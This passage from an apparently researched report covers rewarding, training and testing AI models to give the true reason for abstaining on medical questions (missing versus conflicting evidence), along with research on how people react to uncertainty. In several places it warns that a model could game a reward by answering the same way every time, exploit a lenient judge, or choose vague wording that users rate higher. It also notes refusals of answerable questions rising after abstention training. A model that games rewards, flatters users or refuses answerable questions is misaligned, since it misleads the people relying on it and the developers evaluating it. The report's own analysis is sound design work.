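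Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each needed two paragraphs to answer. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. On test questions of the same type, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, ECE was 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.21 with the new reward. A separate classifier that estimated the ordinary model's confidence did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.07 on the first test and 0.24 on the others, but it required running a second large model.

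More recent work builds on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. But like SuffiCE, these methods train a model to report only how likely it is to be right.

### Why the reward must depend on the reason

Suppose a developer gives every abstention 0 points, as in the scheme above. The model writes eight responses to packet A. Four correctly say no page deals with cramps, and four falsely say the trials disagree. A common training method compares each response with the average for its group. All eight score 0, so training doesn't favour the true reason over the false one. Raising the reward for every abstention to 0.5 wouldn't help, because they would all still score the same.

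The reward therefore has to depend on both the evidence state and the response. The points below are illustrative and don't come from a published system:

| Evidence state | The answer the evidence supports | Any other definite answer | "The sources don't cover this" | "The sources disagree" | "I can't say" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | +1 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Silent | Not possible | −3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
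| Disputed | Not possible | −3 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

"Disputed" here means that nothing about the studies favours either side. If one trial is much stronger than the rest, the developer should treat the question as settled.

With these points, the four true responses to packet A score +1 and the four false ones −1, so training favours the true reason. The penalties also set confidence thresholds in the way Kalai and colleagues describe. A model scores best if it gives a definite answer only when it is more than 75% confident, and a reason for not answering only when it is more than 50% confident in that reason. A model that can't tell absent evidence from contradicting evidence scores best with the vague but true answer "I can't say".

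The mix of training examples matters too. If the three states are equally common, a model that always says "the sources don't cover this" averages −0.33 points. If the sources are silent in 80% of the examples and the other two states split the rest evenly, the same model averages +0.6, so it could score well without reading the sources.

The developer should give Packet D two scores, one for reporting the gap and one for any claim the model then adds from memory. A model that reports the gap and clearly labels the added claim as remembered should earn the point for the gap. With only one score, its response would be marked down in the table as an unsupported answer.

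Some recent training methods already distinguish evidence states. Shan and colleagues, who built the EviBench test of product questions, train models on pairs of inputs with the same question but different evidence. Their reward separately scores the answer, the model's assessment of the evidence state together with its decision whether to abstain, the cited sources, and any conflicting pair of sources. The model earns a bonus for each part it gets right in both versions. The penalty is larger for answering when it should abstain than for abstaining when it could answer. Across four models, this training improved answers and evidence assessment more than training on example responses alone, without increasing needless refusals overall.

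*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) also uses matched versions of each question, with supporting documents, conflicting documents or no support. The trained models abstained when the search had missed the answer and stayed about as accurate when the documents supported an answer. But the method teaches models only to answer or abstain, and how to handle partly relevant documents remains an open problem.

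For questions with missing or contradictory premises, *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) ranks asking for the missing fact first, giving a conditional answer second, and abstaining third. A conditional answer, such as "it may help at the higher dose", suits packet B if the dose may explain the disagreement. A single reward for all forms of caution would treat that answer the same as a refusal.

Developers can also vary how much each example counts in training. *ERA* gives extra weight to examples where the model's memory conflicts with informative documents. Examples with uninformative documents don't get this extra weight, so they have less influence on what the model learns.

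### Training a model to judge each document

*From Evidence to Judgment* trains models to write out their assessment of the evidence before they answer. The model labels each document as supporting, partly supporting or irrelevant, and then chooses one of the five conflict types from the CONFLICTS benchmark. It then gives either an answer with citations or a fixed refusal saying that the evidence is insufficient. When sources disagree, the model should describe both sides instead of refusing, so the training distinguishes conflicting evidence from missing evidence.

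The researchers trained four openly available models on 862 examples. They measured refusals with an F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1. No model scored above 0.429 before training, and all scored at least 0.826 afterwards. Worked examples in the prompt were much less effective, with scores from 0.302 to 0.525 for the three models tested. With a short prompt, two of the models did worse on every measure when trained on the final answers without the written assessments.

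The gain in refusals may partly reflect the test's design. All 128 questions that called for refusal came from one existing collection, while the 608 answerable ones came from elsewhere. The training data included refusals from the same collection, so the models could have learned its style as well as how to recognise missing evidence. A fairer test would include answerable and unanswerable versions of the same questions.

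The evidence for better handling of conflict is weaker. The share of answers that suited the type of conflict rose in seven of eight comparisons, usually by less than ten percentage points, and fell in the eighth. The language models that judged the answers also agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

### Rewarding a model for stopping when it finds a gap

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, observed that models often identify missing information early but keep reasoning. In questions that called for abstention, they needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to find the gap. The researchers therefore rewarded them for stopping soon afterwards:

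reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the position of the first one that mentions the gap. A model that first mentions the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains scores 0.625 if its reasoning is 40 sentences long, and about 0.92 if it is 12 sentences long.

Across four models, training with the new reward raised the share of unanswerable questions the models declined to answer by an average of 17.5 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 14.7%) and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 points. Rewarding only correct responses also raised abstention and preserved accuracy about as well. The new reward's main advantage was that it made the reasoning 44% shorter.

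Tsvilodub and colleagues treat hedging, saying "I don't know" and asking for clarification as abstention. This is reasonable when the aim is to stop a model from inventing a missing number. But their reward doesn't require the model to explain the problem correctly in its answer, and the reward's extra term detects only missing information. Training with this reward would therefore do little to teach a model to report that trials disagree.

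### One example can change how often a model abstains

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained a model on a single arithmetic problem. The task is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, but the problem gives only the rate after the sixteenth minute, not the initial rate. One copy of the model is given the question and an instruction to abstain if it is unanswerable. Another copy is given only the question, and training adjusts its word probabilities to match those of the instructed copy.

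After ten training steps, Qwen3-4B abstained much more often on new unanswerable questions, including ones about history and science:

| Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Answerable questions right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.0% | 90.6% | 66.9% |
| Untrained, with the instruction to abstain | 74.8% | 90.3% | 81.9% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed examples | 76.7% | 90.0% | 82.8% |
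| Trained on 672 unanswerable examples | 83.4% | 89.1% | 86.0% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 86.6% |

The larger Qwen3-8B improved from 68.0% to 87.4% overall. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B reached 73.1%, which was lower than its score with the instruction and no training. After training, both models refused about 3% of answerable questions, up from none.

Adding the missing rate to the payphone problem removed the benefit, so the problem had to be unanswerable to help. But not every unanswerable problem helped. Li and Gu scored 599 of them by how much the instruction changed the model's word probabilities. The two lowest-scoring problems produced almost no gain, but the payphone problem, which ranked 541st, did better than all six others they tested from the list. The score can rule out some poor examples but doesn't reliably find the best one.

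These results suggest that the models could already recognise many gaps, and that a small amount of training made them act on this more often. But Li and Gu tested mainly missing premises, and the instruction allows only two responses, answering or abstaining. A model trained this way might refuse to answer when given packet B, which would hide the five trials from the person asking.

### Turning Cochrane reviews into labels

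Training a model to give medical reasons requires examples with reliable labels. Cochrane reviews are a promising source because they record both a conclusion and the reasons for its GRADE rating. A developer could convert them as follows:

| What the review records | Label | Response to teach |
|---|---|---|
| No eligible study, or none that measured the outcome | Silent | Say that no trial has tested this |
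| Results that differ without a good explanation | Conflicting | Describe the disagreement and weigh the studies |
| Results that differ for a credible reason, such as dose | Apparent conflict | Give an answer for each condition |
| A precise estimate with high or moderate certainty and no serious inconsistency | Settled | Give the answer, even if it is "little or no difference" |
| Consistent results with a wide confidence interval | Inconclusive | Give the range and say that the trials were too small |

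"Inconclusive" needs its own label because trials that were too small still provide some evidence, and their results don't necessarily conflict. The reason for a rating also has to take priority over the grade, because a program given only the grade "moderate" could label conflicting evidence as settled.

The 2020 magnesium review could supply several examples. The label for night cramps in older adults depends on the smallest benefit that matters. The label is "conflicting" for cramps in pregnancy and "silent" for cramps during exercise.

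Each label applies to the studies in the review and may not fit the ones an assistant retrieves. If a search finds only the two unfavourable trials in packet B, those pages don't conflict with each other. The developer would need to give the model the same studies the reviewers used, as MedEvidence does, or relabel the smaller set.

A model may also have memorised the review. It could then give the right conclusion without reading the trials, and training would reward it for doing so. Using reviews published after the model's training cut-off reduces this risk. Developers can also test for memorisation by changing the trial results. If the model still gives the original conclusion, it is probably relying on memory.

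Reviews also become outdated. A label of "silent" from a 2020 review is wrong for an assistant that has found a good trial from 2025. Every label should carry the date of the reviewers' search, and its packet should contain nothing newer. In use, the assistant should report the state of the evidence it has found, with its date, and not present an old conclusion as current.

Raters will also disagree about some labels. If two raters choose "conflicting" and a third chooses "inconclusive", the developer could keep all three votes and give partial credit for the minority label. Leaving out every disputed case would make the labels more consistent but remove many of the hard cases an adviser needs to handle.

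The program that scores free-text answers can introduce further errors. In the study that trained models to judge each document, the models that scored the answers had an agreement with people of 0.78 on whether the cited documents supported the claims, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.41 on whether an answer suited the type of conflict, compared with 0.67 between two people.

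The judge's errors can hide real differences between models. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of true reasons and wrongly accepts 10% of false ones. A model that gives the true reason 90% of the time would score 82%, and one that gives it 60% of the time would score 58%, so a gap of 30 points shrinks to 24. In training, the model could also learn to use phrases that the judge wrongly accepts. *From Evidence to Judgment* proposes rewards that need no judge, such as whether the model's label for each document matches the reference. A person would still need to check whether the final answer gives the reason clearly.

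### A check with matched packets

A developer could test whether a model responds to the evidence state by giving it packets that differ only in that state. Each packet would contain four reports of well-run trials of a treatment with an invented name, so that the model can't rely on memory. The question would always be "Does it help with night cramps?"

| What the four reports say | Right action | Right reason |
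|---|---|---|
| They measured sleep and not cramps: two found an improvement and two did not | Give no verdict and offer to look for other trials | None of the trials measured cramps |
| Two found fewer cramps and two, equally good, found no difference | Report the disagreement | Good trials point in different directions |
| The same, but the favourable trials gave 400 milligrams and the others 50 | Give a separate answer for each dose | Dose may explain the difference |
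| All four found no difference, with narrow confidence intervals | Say "probably not" | Precise trials looked for an effect and found none that matters |
| All four found fewer cramps | Say "probably yes" | The trials agree |

The sleep results in the silent packet are split in the same way as the cramp results in the disputed packet, so a model that only detects disagreement will get the silent packet wrong. The developer can also test the model by keeping the silent packet unchanged and asking whether the treatment improves sleep. The right response then changes from "the trials didn't measure this" to "the trials had conflicting results".

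The reports should be similar in length and mention cramps about equally often, and the developer should shuffle their order between runs. A simple program that counts words should not be able to distinguish the silent packets from the disputed ones. If it can, the model might be using the same clue. The prompt shouldn't list the possible evidence states.

Each response can get one mark for the action and another for the stated reason. If a model declines to give a verdict on the silent packet but says that the trials disagree about cramps, it gets only the first mark. A model gets credit for the whole set only if it gets both marks on all five packets. As in CROWN-QA, a model therefore can't score well by responding the same way every time.

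Scoring whole sets is demanding, because a model that handles each packet correctly 90% of the time would complete only 59% of sets if its errors were independent. The developer would need about 370 sets to measure the share of completed sets to within five percentage points. The developer should report marks for actions and reasons separately to show what needs fixing.

EviBench is the existing test closest to this check, but it lists the states in the prompt and covers products, not treatments. Packets with invented trials would have a different weakness, because their results are easier to compare than those of real studies, so a developer should also test the model on real reviews.

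### HealthBench and the clinical-reasoning rubric

Broader health tests measure things that matched packets can't. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, as providing clinical criteria for each case. HealthBench covers emergency referrals, communication and responses under uncertainty. A model could pass the check above and still fail to send someone with a serious bleed to hospital, and HealthBench is better suited to catch that failure.

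Jiang and colleagues' own rubric, first published in September 2026, rates seven areas of clinical reasoning from 1 to 5. Its scale for expressing uncertainty is useful for packets A and B:

| Score | What the response does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Expresses false certainty |
| 2 | Hedges in general terms, such as "please consult a doctor" |
| 3 | Names the source of the uncertainty |
| 4 | Matches its confidence to the evidence and separates what is established from what is uncertain or missing |
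| 5 | Also explains the important uncertainties and, where relevant, suggests a suitable next step |

An answer of "The evidence is unclear" would probably score 2 for either packet. "None of these pages deals with cramps, so I'd look for trials" could score 5 for packet A, but it would be false for packet B, and a rater would have to read the trials to notice. The rubric separates uncertain from missing information, but its scale has no level specifically for conflict between sources.

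The rubric can also flag a dangerous error separately, so that good scores in other areas can't hide or cancel it. For example, a clinician could flag a response that correctly explains why the evidence from the cramp trials is uncertain but tells someone on a blood thinner that an untested supplement is safe.

The matched packets test whether the stated reason changes when the evidence does. A developer could also have clinicians use the rubric to rate how useful and safe the responses to the five packets are, without knowing which model wrote each response. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether raters using the rubric agree, so at least two clinicians should rate each response independently.

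## How to word the answer, and how readers take it

An assistant can identify the right reason for doubt and still word it so vaguely that the reader misses it. Medical reviewers use standard phrases to report how certain a finding is. Psychologists have tested how people react when experts disagree or admit they don't know.

### The GRADE phrases

Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, give reviewers a set of sentences for reporting a treatment's effect. A reviewer first settles the certainty of the evidence, then judges the size of the effect, and then picks the matching sentence. For supplement X, the main options are:

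| Certainty | Important reduction | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| High | X reduces night cramps | X results in little to no difference in night cramps |
| Moderate | X probably reduces night cramps | X probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | X may reduce night cramps | X may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X on night cramps | The same sentence |

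Reviewers can write "a large reduction" for a larger effect and "reduces slightly" for a smaller one. They can replace "probably" with "likely", and "may" with "the evidence suggests". When certainty is very low, they can also give a direction, as in "X may reduce night cramps but the evidence is very uncertain".

Santesso and colleagues tried out drafts in three workshops and surveyed 110 people. About half of the respondents rejected "likely" for low-certainty evidence, and some complained that "may" could mean "may or may not". All but one of the 85 who answered the question agreed that a statement should combine the size of the effect with the certainty of the evidence.

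However, 72% of the respondents were specialists in review or guideline methods, and only 13% described themselves as readers of reviews. Respondents also judged whether each phrase was acceptable, not what they understood by it. The survey therefore shows that specialists can agree on the wording, but it doesn't show that someone with cramps would take "probably" and "may" to mean different things.

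### What the phrases leave out

An early version of the system varied its wording according to why reviewers had lowered the grade. It used "we are very uncertain" when they had lowered it twice for imprecision, and "possibly" when they had lowered it once for imprecision and once for risk of bias. Santesso and colleagues dropped this distinction because the level of certainty already reflects the doubt, whatever its cause. Little was lost, since few readers would have guessed the reason from "possibly".

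But the remaining phrases don't give the reason either. In the earlier example, one small trial in runners and six contradictory trials in pregnant women both had very low certainty, so a pregnant woman would read that the evidence is "very uncertain" in both cases.

The phrases can also hide a conflict completely. The four conflicting trials in the earlier example could get a "moderate" grade. The standard sentence would then be "X probably reduces night cramps", although two of the trials found more cramps with X.

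Packet A has no phrase because there is no evidence to grade. An assistant that described it as "very uncertain" would imply that studies exist.

Santesso and colleagues also let reviewers give the estimate, its confidence interval and the grade instead of a single sentence. An assistant could do this and add the main reason for the grade. They warn against applying the phrases automatically because the result can be a monotonous list, as it would be if an assistant just looked up the sentence for each outcome.

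### Whether models' wording follows their evidence

Models don't reliably use even the standard words. In Gumus's test, models that could read the Cochrane review left out "may" or "might" in about half of the answers that needed either word.

*BLUFF-1000*, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models word their answers more cautiously when their sources are worse. It has 500 questions, each with a clear set of sources and an ambiguous set. One score measures how much a model's confidence falls and its hedging rises when the ambiguous set replaces the clear one. All seven models tested matched their wording poorly to the quality of the sources, though the researchers describe their findings as "not definitive".

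The benchmark is less useful for telling packet A from packet B. *BLUFF-1000* groups unreliable, irrelevant and contradictory sources together, so a model that wrote "the evidence is unclear" every time could get credit for hedging. Another of its scores counts a hedge as appropriate when the answer is wrong, so the hedge in a correct answer such as "X may help, but two of the five trials found no relief" would count against the model.

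*NAACL* (2026) reports that contradictory or irrelevant documents tend to make models more confident. It also describes a way to train models to state their confidence more accurately. Training on about 2,000 examples reduced calibration error by 10.9% on similar questions and 8.0% on other kinds.

### How people react to disagreement

Two forecasters might both put the chance of rain at 30% to 50%, or one might say 30% and the other 50%. Both pairs give much the same information, but people tend to prefer the pair that agrees. In *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) found in three studies that people preferred vague sources that agreed over precise sources that conflicted. People also considered the conflicting sources less credible.

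Smithson offers two explanations. Disagreement may make people suspect that the sources are unreliable. It also forces people to disagree with at least one source, whereas they can accept both when the sources are vague but agree.

The preference was strong when the possible outcome was good, but people were almost evenly split when it was bad. When a bad outcome was likely or a good one unlikely, they preferred the conflicting sources. So someone who asks whether X relieves cramps may react differently to disagreement than someone who asks whether it causes bleeding. People found the disagreeing sources less credible whether the possible outcome was good or bad.

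Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, measured the preference in 470 North American adults. Each participant imagined running a gallery and chose which pair of art experts to hire. In one version, the experts had examined 20 artworks:

| Pair of experts | Their report |
|---|---|
| Certain | Both say 10 are genuine |
| Unsure | Both say between 8 and 12 are genuine |
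| Disagreeing | One says 8 are genuine, the other says 12 |

People who read summaries like these chose the certain pair over each of the other pairs more than 80% of the time. They chose the unsure experts over those who disagreed 65% of the time, but this fell to 57% when they saw the experts' verdicts on each artwork. More detail seems to make disagreement a little easier to accept, although the choices were hypothetical and had no stakes.

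*An Experimental Investigation of Treatment Decisions under Ambiguity and Conflict* (Shou, Gulliver and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in medical decisions. In May 2020, the researchers asked 805 Australians to choose between two imaginary treatments for Covid-19. Half of the participants read figures for the share of patients who would be cured, and half for the share who would remain ill. For one treatment, two medical experiments both put this share at 50%. For the other, some participants read that both experiments gave a range of 35% to 65%, and others read that one experiment gave 35% and the other 65%.

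People trusted the uncertain results less than the precise ones, and the gap was larger when the experiments disagreed. They were also less willing to choose the treatment with conflicting results. But the type of uncertainty explained only a small part of the differences between people's choices.

People may dislike conflicting information most when they can compare it directly with vague information. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, people chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one, and it made no difference to their choices whether the uncertainty came from a range or from conflicting sources. When they chose between a range and conflicting sources, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting sources. Someone who gets one answer from an assistant has no vaguer version to compare it with, so the reaction may be milder than in the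 gallery experiment.

All of these experiments compare disagreement with vagueness, not with an absence of evidence. A range of 35% to 65% is still an estimate, while packet A contains no estimate.

### How people react to gaps in knowledge

Studies of science news come closer to the difference between packets A and B. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 68 experiments with 38,947 participants in total. They sorted the messages by the type of uncertainty:

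| Type of uncertainty | Example | Effects on belief, credibility or intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Experts or studies contradict each other | Negative in 17 of the 48 publications |
| Known gap | "Much remains unknown" | Mixed |
| Range or probability | 7 to 15 centimetres | Mostly positive or none |
| Science may change | This is the best information available now | Mixed, with few studies |

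Gustafson and Rice conclude that disagreement never had a positive effect, but in one study on their list it improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. They also conclude that ranges never had a negative effect, but in another listed study a range made the source seem less expert, though more trustworthy. The general pattern still holds, but many of the studies were small, and the review mostly records whether effects were significant rather than how large they were.

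Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, estimated the sizes from 71 studies with 62,895 participants. The figures are in standard deviations, so 0.1 is a small effect:

| Type of uncertainty | How uncertain people felt | Credibility | Attitude to the message's topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | +0.41 | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.12 |
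| Gap in knowledge | +0.29 | +0.09 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Range or probability | +0.13 | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.15 |

None of the three types significantly changed what people intended to do. The confidence interval for disagreement's effect on credibility ran from −0.19 to 0.02, so a large average loss of credibility is unlikely, though disagreement may still have some effect. The figure of −0.15 for ranges comes from only three studies.

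Health advice needs some caution because the three types, taken together, lowered credibility slightly for health topics (by 0.08) but not for environmental or technological ones. The loss was also larger in countries where people are less comfortable with uncertainty, although most of that evidence comes from one international study. Studies are hard to compare because researchers measure uncertainty in such different ways. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) found 68 measures in 58 studies.

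### Would a precise reason cost trust?

These results support an objection to describing packet B in full. If disagreement puts readers off, an honest account of the five trials might make them distrust the assistant or ignore sound advice, so it might seem safer to say only that "the evidence is uncertain."

Part of this objection treats a correct reaction as a harm. Gustafson and Rice count any drop in readers' belief in a message as a negative effect. But if the message is "X relieves night cramps" and two of the five trials found no relief, readers should believe it less. The harm would come from exaggerating a dispute, for example by giving one weak trial the same prominence as a large, careful one.

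Losing readers' trust would matter, but readers may not blame an assistant that only reports on the disagreeing trials in packet B. In the experiments on conflict, the sources that lost credibility were the ones that disagreed. The messages in those experiments came from scientists, journalists, officials and other human experts, so people may react differently to an AI assistant. Their reaction could depend on how much they already rely on it.

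Hiding uncertainty can also reduce trust later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults either a confident or an uncertain version of a government announcement about how well Covid-19 vaccines worked. Everyone then read conflicting information. Trust in the government and willingness to be vaccinated fell further among those who had read the confident version. Someone told that "X works" could react similarly on finding the two unfavourable trials.

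That experiment compared confidence with uncertainty. Two studies in Gustafson and Rice's review are more relevant to the choice between a vague hedge and a specific one. In one, with 5,633 participants, describing uncertainty in words slightly reduced trust, but giving a numerical range did not. In the other, on climate change, a range made a message more credible, but the benefit disappeared when the message also mentioned what remained unknown. An assistant that has a useful range should therefore give it without adding a general warning out of habit.

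The main argument for giving a specific reason is that packets A and B call for different next steps. Someone told only that "the evidence is unclear, so ask your doctor" wouldn't know whether to look for trials or ask the doctor to compare the existing ones.

Developers should also be careful about training assistants on users' ratings. If people prefer vagueness to conflict, a model could get better ratings by describing packet B as "uncertain" than by reporting that the trials disagree. A developer could test this by showing people both versions and measuring both how much they like the answer and whether they choose a sensible next step.

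### Three vague hedges rewritten

A specific answer should cover what the assistant searched, what it found, why doubt remains and what would settle the question. The versions below add invented details. In packet B, the five trials are similar in dose, patients and quality. In packet C, the trial had 2,000 participants, and its confidence interval ran from 0.3 fewer cramps a week to 0.2 more.

| Packet | Vague hedge | Rewritten answer |
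|---|---|---|
| A: silent pages | "There is limited evidence that X helps with cramps." | "I can't tell yet. I ran one web search for X and night cramps and read five pages. They cover its price, manufacture and effect on sleep, but none mentions cramps. A good trial in people with night cramps would settle it, and I can check a trial register for one." |
| B: split trials | "The evidence on X is mixed, and results may vary." | "The trials disagree. I searched for trials of X for night cramps and found five. Three found fewer cramps and two found no difference. They used similar doses, patients and methods, so I can't explain the split. A larger trial could settle it. If X is safe for you, you could try it for a month and count your cramps." |
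| C: precise trial, no relief | "Research hasn't proved that X works." | "Probably not. I searched for trials of X for night cramps and found one, with 2,000 adults. On average, X prevented at most about one cramp every three weeks, and possibly none. The trial left out pregnant women, so it may not apply to them. A trial in pregnant women would settle that." |

The hedge for packet A is wrong because "limited evidence" implies that some evidence favours X. The hedge for packet B is true, but "results may vary" suggests that X works for some people and not others, which the trials may not have shown. The hedge for packet C makes it sound as if X had never been tested, when there was a large trial.

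The assistant should describe its search so that the reader can judge how much a failure to find something means. It should also label anything it adds from memory.

If one trial in packet B were much stronger than the others, the answer should begin with that trial's result. Someone who takes a blood thinner should speak to a pharmacist before trying X.

The rewritten answers are several times as long as the hedges, and many people want short ones. In a Pew survey reported in TechTarget's *Patients unsure what to trust amid health information overload*, 72% of respondents said it was extremely important that health information be simple and easy to understand. But a specific reason need not be long. "The trials disagree" is shorter than "the evidence is unclear". An assistant could give just the reason and the next step at first, and add the rest if the person asks:

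- Packet A: "None of the pages I found mentions cramps. Shall I look for trials?"
- Packet B: "Good trials disagree, and I can't see why. Shall I go through them?"
- Packet C: "Probably not. A large trial found no difference big enough to matter. Are you pregnant, or is there anything else that might make your case different?"
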